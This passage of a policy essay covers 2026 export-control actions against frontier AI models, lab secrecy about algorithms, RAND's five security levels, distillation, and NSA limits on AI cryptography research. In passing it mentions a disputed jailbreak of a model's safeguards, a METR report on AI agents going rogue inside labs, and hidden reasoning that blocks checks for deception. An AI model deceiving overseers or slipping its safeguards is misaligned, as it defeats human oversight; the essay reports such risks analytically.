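| Result | Never enforced | Lifted after new safeguards |

The allies lost access along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order took it away within days. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order barred its foreign staff from continuing. The institute could have checked the disputed jailbreak independently, so the order removed one of the better sources of evidence about whether it was needed.

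American defenders lost the models too. The administration had been discussing giving its main civilian cyberdefence agency full access to Mythos, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. Glasswing members could still use Anthropic's older models, but for two weeks they could not use its best model to find flaws before attackers did.

There is a serious case for acting fast. An attacker can use a jailbreak within hours, while a normal export rule takes months, and a public notice could have alerted attackers to the weakness. Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process required for licences. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly backed the order, arguing that some things matter more than revenue. A model that runs on its developer's servers is also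 unusually easy to withdraw and, if officials were wrong, to restore within weeks, whereas they can never recall leaked weights.

The need for speed is a better reason for shutting a model down temporarily than for having no published standard for restoring access. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to restore access and whether the government had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least use an existing category for newly controlled items to publish the technical thresholds that concern it.

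Even without such a standard, the order changed how companies behave. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the executive order's procedure, which makes the procedure less voluntary than it looks. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, after showing officials what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step before a wider release in the following weeks. Axios reports that the company called the reviews unsustainable.

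This arrangement came closer to safety-based control than the order against Anthropic did, because officials examined the models' abilities before the public could use them. But the officials announced no standard for passing, and the companies cooperated partly because they feared another letter.

### Models that stay inside the company

Access controls can do little about a model that nobody outside the company uses. A developer can train a model stronger than Mythos 5, run it in an American data centre and never apply for a licence. 4E091 would have allowed this, because weights that stay in the country are not an export. Within Anthropic, the June order applied only to foreign employees, so their American colleagues could legally have continued working. The executive order's 30-day period is counted back from a public release, so a model that is never publicly released may never enter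 the process.

Chatham House points out that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow frontier AI development, because the model already exists by then. Some of its dangers are also already present, since a spy can steal the weights or the developer can lose control of the model while using it for research. Internal use already matters a great deal because AI is speeding up AI research.

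Controls on release may make this problem worse. If launching a model can lead to its sudden worldwide shutdown, a company has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer, where outside testers cannot examine it. Officials could detect such a model only if developers had to report or test it during training or before internal use, and neither 4E091 nor the June order required that.

### Models that anyone can download

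Lutnick's order worked because Anthropic could switch the models off. No one could have switched off an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7, which by Anthropic's account found the same flaws and remained available throughout. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so an open-weight model with the abilities of Mythos 5 would fail the standard applied to Fable 5 as soon as it was released.

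If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one should match Mythos 5 between December 2026 and January 2027. Restricting access can therefore give defenders about half a year to repair their systems before attackers have a comparable tool. The delay is useful only if defenders can use the restricted model in the meantime. The order prevented this in its first two weeks, but the approved list of 26 June allowed it for some American organisations.

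Because 4E091 exempted published weights, an American developer would have needed a licence to give its weights to one Polish company, but not to publish them for the whole world. A foreign developer that trained a model on controlled chips could also have avoided the rule by publishing the weights. BIS made the exemption in 2025 because it judged open-weight models too weak to justify a control, and it promised to keep monitoring the risk. By the time it removed 4E091, open-weight models were within months of the frontier.

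The United States could require American companies to test models before publishing them, but that would not bind Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, because Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American hardware to train their models.

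## Secrecy about algorithms in AI companies

Chip controls are much less effective if a rival can make up for missing hardware with better algorithms. The leading American companies have protected their algorithms mainly by publishing less about them. They began doing so in 2019 for both safety and profit, though no law required it.

### How the laboratories stopped publishing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in steps, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had described the design in a paper, but held back the weights, data and training code. By August two researchers from Brown University had trained a model of the same size with about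 $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so its safety motive is easy to believe. But by 2020 it was selling access to GPT-3, and it published a detailed paper on the model without releasing the weights. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, training data, compute and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected this to change.

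Google also became more guarded about publishing research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals, including on safety. The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* describes this report and accounts from other laboratories.

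By 2026 companies were also withholding evidence about how fast their own research was going. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It notes that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. The later assessment dealt with how a company speeds up its research, which is much closer to a trade secret.

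A company's stated reason for a redaction rarely settles whether its motive is safety or profit, but its choice of what to withhold can help. A company concerned only with safety would publish its safety results, even embarrassing ones, and hide methods that make dangerous abilities cheaper to develop, while one concerned only with profit would hide whatever helps competitors or hurts sales. DeepMind's reported caution about publishing unflattering papers fits only the profit motive. Anthropic's redactions fit both, because a faster rival threatens Anthropic's revenue and, if the rival is careless, everyone's safety.

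### What RAND means by an insight

The fullest study of how to protect such knowledge is by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published for RAND in July 2026. They define an algorithmic insight as any new know-how that materially improves an AI system's performance or ease of deployment, not only techniques that save compute. Insights can include changes to the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, improvements to post-training (the work that turns a raw model into a useful one), and ways to run a finished model faster and better. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it, but excludes model weights, raw data and anything already public.

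Some insights are easier to guard than others. A short trick is harder to protect than tens of thousands of lines of code because anyone can memorise it. The difficulty also depends on how many employees need the insight for their work, and whether it exists in documents, in software or only in people's heads. Outsiders can infer some insights from a product's behaviour. The study finds no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

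Ten of the study's 20 experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. The experts judged whether each route of attack was feasible for each class of attacker, and whether defences could stop it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight of the experts and asked participants to comment on a draft.

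The levels therefore rest on informed opinion rather than on tests against real attackers. Most of the experts came from security, and the study lists only one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was reasonably qualified to judge attacks but poorly placed to estimate how much the defences would slow research.

### Five levels of security

Each level is meant to stop a particular class of attacker and includes all the measures below it.

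| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, staff monitoring, no personal devices |
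| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment; travel and publication rules |
| 5 | Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style clearances, no remote work |

The study estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 level-4 operations a year. Only a handful of leading AI laboratories exist, so a state that cared about AI could attack each of them many times. The study says that level 4 can "likely" stop most routine state operations, but only that level 5, its top level, could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority ones.

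RAND had earlier published a similar scale for model weights. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2 of that scale, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Level 2 is well short of what RAND thinks a company needs to defend against a foreign intelligence service.

### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

A company can restrict how fast data leaves the servers that hold its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of two terabytes. If the servers can send out no more than 100 kilobytes per second, copying it takes

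$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{10^5} = 2 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 230 \text{ days.}$$

At that speed, a two-page description of a training technique would leak in a fraction of a second, and an employee could also memorize it. A company cannot keep its insights only on servers either, because researchers have to discuss them, write them down and turn them into code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which an algorithmic insight could leak. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six that matter mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking. The experts worried most about people, including staff who say too much at conferences or parties, former employees, and recruits whom a foreign service has placed or bribed. Amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend on the defender's carelessness rather than the attacker's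 skill. An internal AI assistant that can search all of a company's code adds another risk, because it may show users something they have no permission to see.

### How compartments work

The experts agreed that compartmentalisation, which General Groves used in the Manhattan Project, is essential for protecting insights. A rough calculation shows why. If *n* people know an insight and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

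$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance (*p*) of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 63% when 1,000 people know it and 3% when 30 do. The real benefit of restricting access is probably smaller, because a capable spy agency would concentrate on those 30 people.

The study illustrates the levels with a fictional company whose training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the method depends on which training data is used. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, she asks her manager, and the training team's leader sends a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, each team has a codeword, and the software logs the summary being sent and raises an alert because this is the first transfer between the two teams.

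At level 4, two people must approve Dr Chen's request, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on training. Staff who can't read the technical content pass on her request, two researchers write the summary inside a sealed building, and a security officer reviews it before someone carries it to her by hand. A thief who broke into her team's systems would learn nothing about the training recipe. But getting an answer could take days instead of a message to a colleague, and she might never find out if she had asked the wrong question.

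Compartmentalization is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Staff at Oak Ridge stored uranium dangerously because, for secrecy, they weren't told the physics. An AI safety researcher with access to only one compartment could similarly miss a hazard that can be seen only by combining information from several.

### What the top levels would cost

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice and would hardly slow anyone down. Staff would begin to notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change what it is like to work at an AI company.

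Under level 4, the company would limit international travel, require staff to report relationships, review their publications and social media posts, and restrict remote work to approved places. Under level 5, staff with the most sensitive knowledge would need clearance from a single country, and the company would not routinely share insights with its foreign employees. These rules would badly hurt recruitment because American laboratories employ many foreigners. Senior managers would have to approve travel to risky places, and some staff might have to live at or beside the site. Secure buildings and clearance systems can take years to set up, and a company would probably need the government's help.

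The study doesn't estimate how much speed or money would be lost. Its experts disagreed more about whether the benefits justify these losses than about how large the losses are. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought that measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the expense.

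In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts a 10% slowdown as the price of security because he assumes that rivals would otherwise steal everything. A simple formula shows how much depends on that assumption. If a laboratory works at speed *v*, as a fraction of its full speed, and a share *s* of its new insights leaks, the progress it keeps to itself is

$$v \times (1 - s).$$

Aschenbrenner compares a laboratory that works at 90% speed and leaks nothing (0.9 × 1 = 0.9) with one that works at full speed and leaks everything (1 × 0 = 0). With the same 10% loss of speed, strict security would still be worthwhile if it cut leaks from 50% to 20%, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 is more than 0.5. If it cut them only from 20% to 15%, the laboratory would end up slightly worse off, with 0.77 instead of 0.8. Strict security therefore makes sense when leaks are common and the measures work, but outsiders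 know little about how common leaks are or how well the measures work.

### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft from an American AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and founded an AI company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024.

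In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the other seven counts and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company, a Chinese start-up investor and three of the investor's funds and affiliates. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

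Aschenbrenner called Ding's arrest "probably just the tip of the iceberg". That may be true, because less skilled thieves are easier to catch, but the case itself doesn't show it. Ding took information about Google's chips and the hardware and software that let its data centres train large models, not the recipe for a model. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had built anything with it. The case does show that an ordinary employee could copy secrets for nearly a year, and RAND doesn't assume that a company below security level 3 can stop insiders.

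In 2023, a hacker with no known link to a government broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers.

### Staff who change employers

Much knowledge spreads legally when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers with offers that OpenAI's chief executive put as high as $100 million. Trade-secret law forbids new employees to hand over specific secrets, but they still remember which approaches worked. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally" even when nobody changes employer.

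This mostly spreads knowledge among American laboratories. It does little direct harm to a national lead, but it creates more places from which a foreign intelligence service could steal that knowledge.

### Distillation

A competitor can also learn from a model's answers. In the original form of distillation, a new model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that an existing one (the teacher) gives to each possible next word. Training reduces the quantity

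$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i,$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal its answers but not all of these probabilities, so a competitor collects many answers and trains the student to reproduce them.

DeepSeek showed how well this works in its January 2025 paper on R1, its first well-known reasoning model. The company used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller open-weight models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead gave it the kind of training that had produced R1's reasoning.

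DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a company can also copy a competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. To make copying harder, companies can block suspicious accounts and show users less of a model's reasoning. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its reasoning models since it released the first, o1, in September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning also keeps outside researchers from checking it for signs of deception.

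Distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it, which helps explain why a follower can use it to narrow the gap with the leader but probably not close it.

### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

RAND classes the reasoning model as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the successful ones. It also said that more of this training gave better results, but it withheld the details. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published its method.

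The central idea takes one line. The model writes a group of answers to a problem whose correct answer is known, and each answer gets a reward *r*, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek published this formula in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The method raised the score of DeepSeek's V3 base model on the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without any worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

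OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 may have contained some of those outputs. Even if distillation helped, DeepSeek evidently understood how to train a reasoning model, because it explained the method well enough for others to use it.

For this kind of advance, a capable rival could work out the core of the frontier method within months from public research and the knowledge that the method worked. The rival still needed a lot of hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for V3, but that figure excluded earlier experiments, and RAND cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

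It is harder to say how much of the rest a rival could rediscover. Data-cleaning methods and failed experiments leave few traces in a finished model, though a list of the failures could save a rival months of work. Such details probably stay secret longest, whereas a striking new ability gives competitors a strong hint about where to look. If a rival would find an insight on its own within six months, security can delay that rival by six months at most.

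DeepSeek's openness has helped American companies too. They can read its papers while keeping their own methods secret, so knowledge shared this way flows mainly from China to the United States.

### Does secrecy make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but one or two months would leave none. As with chip controls, nothing obliges a company to spend the extra time on safety.

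A narrower argument for secrecy doesn't depend on a race between countries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training methods are cheap, so a small team could use them to make a public model much more capable. If such a method made it easier for people without expertise to build weapons, withholding it would keep it from careless or malicious developers everywhere, including in the United States. This is the best safety case for secrecy, but it supports hiding particular dangerous techniques rather than everything a competitor might want.

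Companies can also keep safety research secret. A company that finds a reliable way to stop models from cheating on tasks has a more useful product, and so a reason not to share the method. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests other motives. A company may want a head start if regulation tightens, or may not want people to ask why it doesn't use an expensive safeguard it invented. When the research stays secret, competitors release models they could have made safer, and several laboratories pay for the same research.

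The evidence that AI companies withhold safety research is mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to extreme risks. But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said they had broad freedom to publish, limited mainly by the time it takes. The essay suggests that ordinary causes, such as lack of time, may explain most unpublished safety work, which seems right. Still, there is evidence of commercial secrecy about safety in a related industry. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people who worked on self-driving cars said their companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant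 to share crash data.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Only an evaluator with access to private data could have reached that conclusion, and readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

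Companies can keep whole models secret too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the top mathematics competition, and it did so for months. AI Frontiers argues that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has little reason to sell that AI to competitors, so the most capable systems may be the ones outsiders know least about. This secrecy could give a few executives great power. Dividing work into compartments adds to the problem because fewer employees understand the whole project and could object to it. RAND's framework includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but employees can report only what they are allowed to see.

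### Sharing safety findings and withholding the rest

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI proposed a compromise. It expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, but to share more work on safety, policy and standards.

In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description doesn't mention sharing methods for fixing these problems. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests tax breaks for companies that publish useful safety work, outside audits of what they hold back, and short research notes that take less effort than full papers. It also considers a legal duty to publish, but doubts that anyone could enforce it.

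Confidential access for outsiders is easier to arrange. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within its own staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. AI Frontiers recommends that the government require similar openness about companies' most capable internal models and test them earlier in development. Each additional reader could leak information, but a few vetted evaluators add little to the risk from a company's own staff.

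All such schemes depend on telling safety research apart from capability research, which is often impossible. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 as a way to make AI do what people want. It later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, whose profits paid for more capable models. *On closed-door AI safety research* treats it as a hard case for that reason, while RAND uses it to show how much a thief could have gained by stealing it before publication.

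For some findings, it is easier to decide whether to publish. A test that reveals deception, or a report that a common training method makes models less honest, helps other developers look for these problems without making their models much stronger. Details of an unfixed way around a model's safeguards should usually stay private. When a method improves both safety and capability, someone has to weigh the two effects, and for now that is usually the company that would profit from keeping the method secret.

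Private sharing among the leading companies would avoid some of these problems, but it would not reach the developers who matter most for non-proliferation. A careless start-up, or a Chinese laboratory that has never published a safety evaluation, cannot use a safeguard that only the four signatories know about.

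## Government limits on publishing research

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which results to withhold. In late 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began to take part in those decisions for research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. It had tried to restrain outside cryptographers once before, in the 1970s, and mostly failed.

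### What the NSA asked for

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their work on cryptography and to let only a small team, working closely with the agency, do any further research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google also paused in November and that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. It also reports that the NSA had shown the companies rules it was considering. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would limit how their customers could use AI for cryptography. Reuters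 could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, who don't fully agree. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports the request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Still, some government involvement seems certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that who sees such work and when is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make".

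### What the companies withheld

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

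The statement did not name the affected systems, and the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings. They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Neither company publicly refused anything. The statement doesn't mention a pause or a request for one. The closest it comes to disagreement is citing with approval the view of Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

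Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution about disclosing a discovery, because the owners of a vulnerable system need time to repair it. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most academic cryptographers would probably agree with her.

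Her distinction shows that the dispute is over the pause, since hardly anyone wants the companies to publish their methods now. A pause goes much further than withholding those methods because it stops researchers from finding other weaknesses that defenders could fix. The proposed first look raises a different problem, because the NSA also breaks codes and might prefer to exploit a weakness rather than report it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, an article for the think tank ITIF, Castro (2026) recalls that the agency secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, partly by influencing an official standard for generating keys. The standards body withdrew the affected algorithm after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

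### The dispute of 1977 to 1982

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system of this kind. *Scientific American* described it and told readers they could get the full paper by sending MIT a stamped envelope.

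The NSA objected to academic research on cryptography because foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not read, and academics might accidentally discover weaknesses in American ciphers.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference at Cornell. He warned that presenting or publishing cryptographic research could violate arms-export law. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA denied having prompted him. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper while its lawyers studied the question, then sent it out that December. Stanford's lawyer advised that Hellman's students were at more risk than he was, so Hellman read their papers at Cornell while they stood beside him. No one was prosecuted. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring a license under the arms-export rules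 to publish this kind of research would be unconstitutional.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In January 1979 he made his case publicly, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency, and suggested that the government might need new legal powers over cryptographic research. The American Council on Education set up a study group that included NSA officials and academic cryptographers. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, the agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and a small advisory committee would hear disagreements. Researchers would remain free to publish regardless of the outcome. One member, the cryptographer George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would do more harm than good.

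The NSA's review changed very little. The published figures are rough, but the agency seems to have objected to fewer than ten of about 200 papers submitted during the 1980s. Authors changed most of those and withdrew the rest. The small number could mean that the agency showed restraint or that academics had found little that worried it, but it isn't evidence that the review protected much.

Meanwhile, cryptography researchers were organising openly. They held the first annual Crypto conference at Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded an international association the next year. Once many researchers were reading each other's drafts, the NSA could do little to stop a paper from spreading. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox agreed, but copies had already gone to reviewers. One reached John Gilmore, a programmer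 and civil-liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

The voluntary scheme of 1981 resembled the committee that had screened American physics papers in 1940, but the physicists were about to join a war effort, while the cryptographers were building careers in a new academic subject. AI companies in 2026 are somewhere between these two groups. They already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so not publishing harms them less than it would have harmed Hellman's students. There are also few enough of them that the government can contact each one directly.

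### Secret from birth

The strongest American restriction on scientific information is in the Atomic Energy Act. Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but under the act, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their explosive material is secret automatically, until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this "born secret". The rule is usually read to cover even a weapon design that a private citizen works out from published physics.

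The government tested this reading in 1979, when it asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing Howard Morland's article on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the principle from unclassified sources, factory tours and interviews. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

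The government's case weakened when a researcher found that officials had mistakenly put reports containing much of the sensitive material on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, then set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator, which a newspaper in Madison printed on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article. By suing, the government had also publicly confirmed that Morland was broadly right.

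No appeals court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The main precedent against it is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, the one lawyers quote most often, would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. But the case involved no statute like the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Warren relied on that difference.

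The Atomic Energy Act does not cover algorithmic insights, such as a way of breaking codes or a cheaper way to train a model, because they are not nuclear information. But if an AI system worked out part of a nuclear bomb design, the act could make its answer secret from the moment it appeared. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define in advance what counts as secret. That is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the same improvement in training can serve a chatbot or a cyberweapon.

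### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government power over ideas it neither owns nor paid for. If a defence agency thinks a patent would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold it and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Anyone who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. More than 5,000 orders are in force. Inventors can claim compensation.

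The NSA used this law in the first cryptography dispute. In April 1978 Davida, who taught at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device. His university protested, and the government lifted the order within about two months. In early 1987 Shamir and two colleagues in Israel received an order after applying for an American patent on a method of proving one's identity. It required them to warn every American who knew about the method, although they had already described it at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order.

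Such an order could cover an AI company's insight, including a training technique, but only if the company applied for a patent. A company can avoid the law by keeping the idea as a trade secret, as the companies that worry officials most already do.

### Published research and export controls

Export controls can restrict technical knowledge as well as goods, but US rules exempt two large categories: anything already published, and fundamental research. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share and have not agreed to restrict. President Reagan set the general policy in 1985, after a National Academy of Sciences panel had advised against broad controls on universities. Under that policy, the government should classify any results of federally funded fundamental research that it needs to restrict, and leave the rest unrestricted.

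Under these exemptions, an AI company may need a licence to share a controlled insight with one foreign engineer but usually needs none to publish it. The exemption for published model weights has the same odd result. Most training techniques are not currently on the control list, though the Commerce Department could try to add some, or send a company a private letter as it did to Anthropic in June.

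Researchers who accept a government limit on publishing, even through a voluntary agreement with the NSA, probably lose the exemption for fundamental research, so their employer might then need licences for foreign members of the team. Geo News reports one source's worry that cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own work if it were classified. A clearance rule would have much the same effect, because it selects people mainly by nationality.

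### Code as speech

In the early 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon under export law. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The system had no firm deadlines and gave applicants no proper way to appeal to a court.

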